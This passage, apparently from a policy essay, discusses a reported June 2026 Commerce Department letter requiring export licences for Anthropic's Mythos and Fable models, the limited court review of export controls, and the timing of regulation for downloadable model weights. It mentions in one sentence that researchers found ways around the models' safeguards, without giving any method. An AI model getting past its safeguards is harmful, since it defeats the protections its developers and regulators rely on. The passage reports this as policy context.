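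The federal government used a less precise tool when it restricted Anthropic in June. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. The department may have been right about the danger, but a company that disagrees has little chance of quickly proving it wrong.

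If a model's weights will be downloadable, the regulator's last chance to act is before they are published. At that point there is no emergency to observe, and the evidence is test results.
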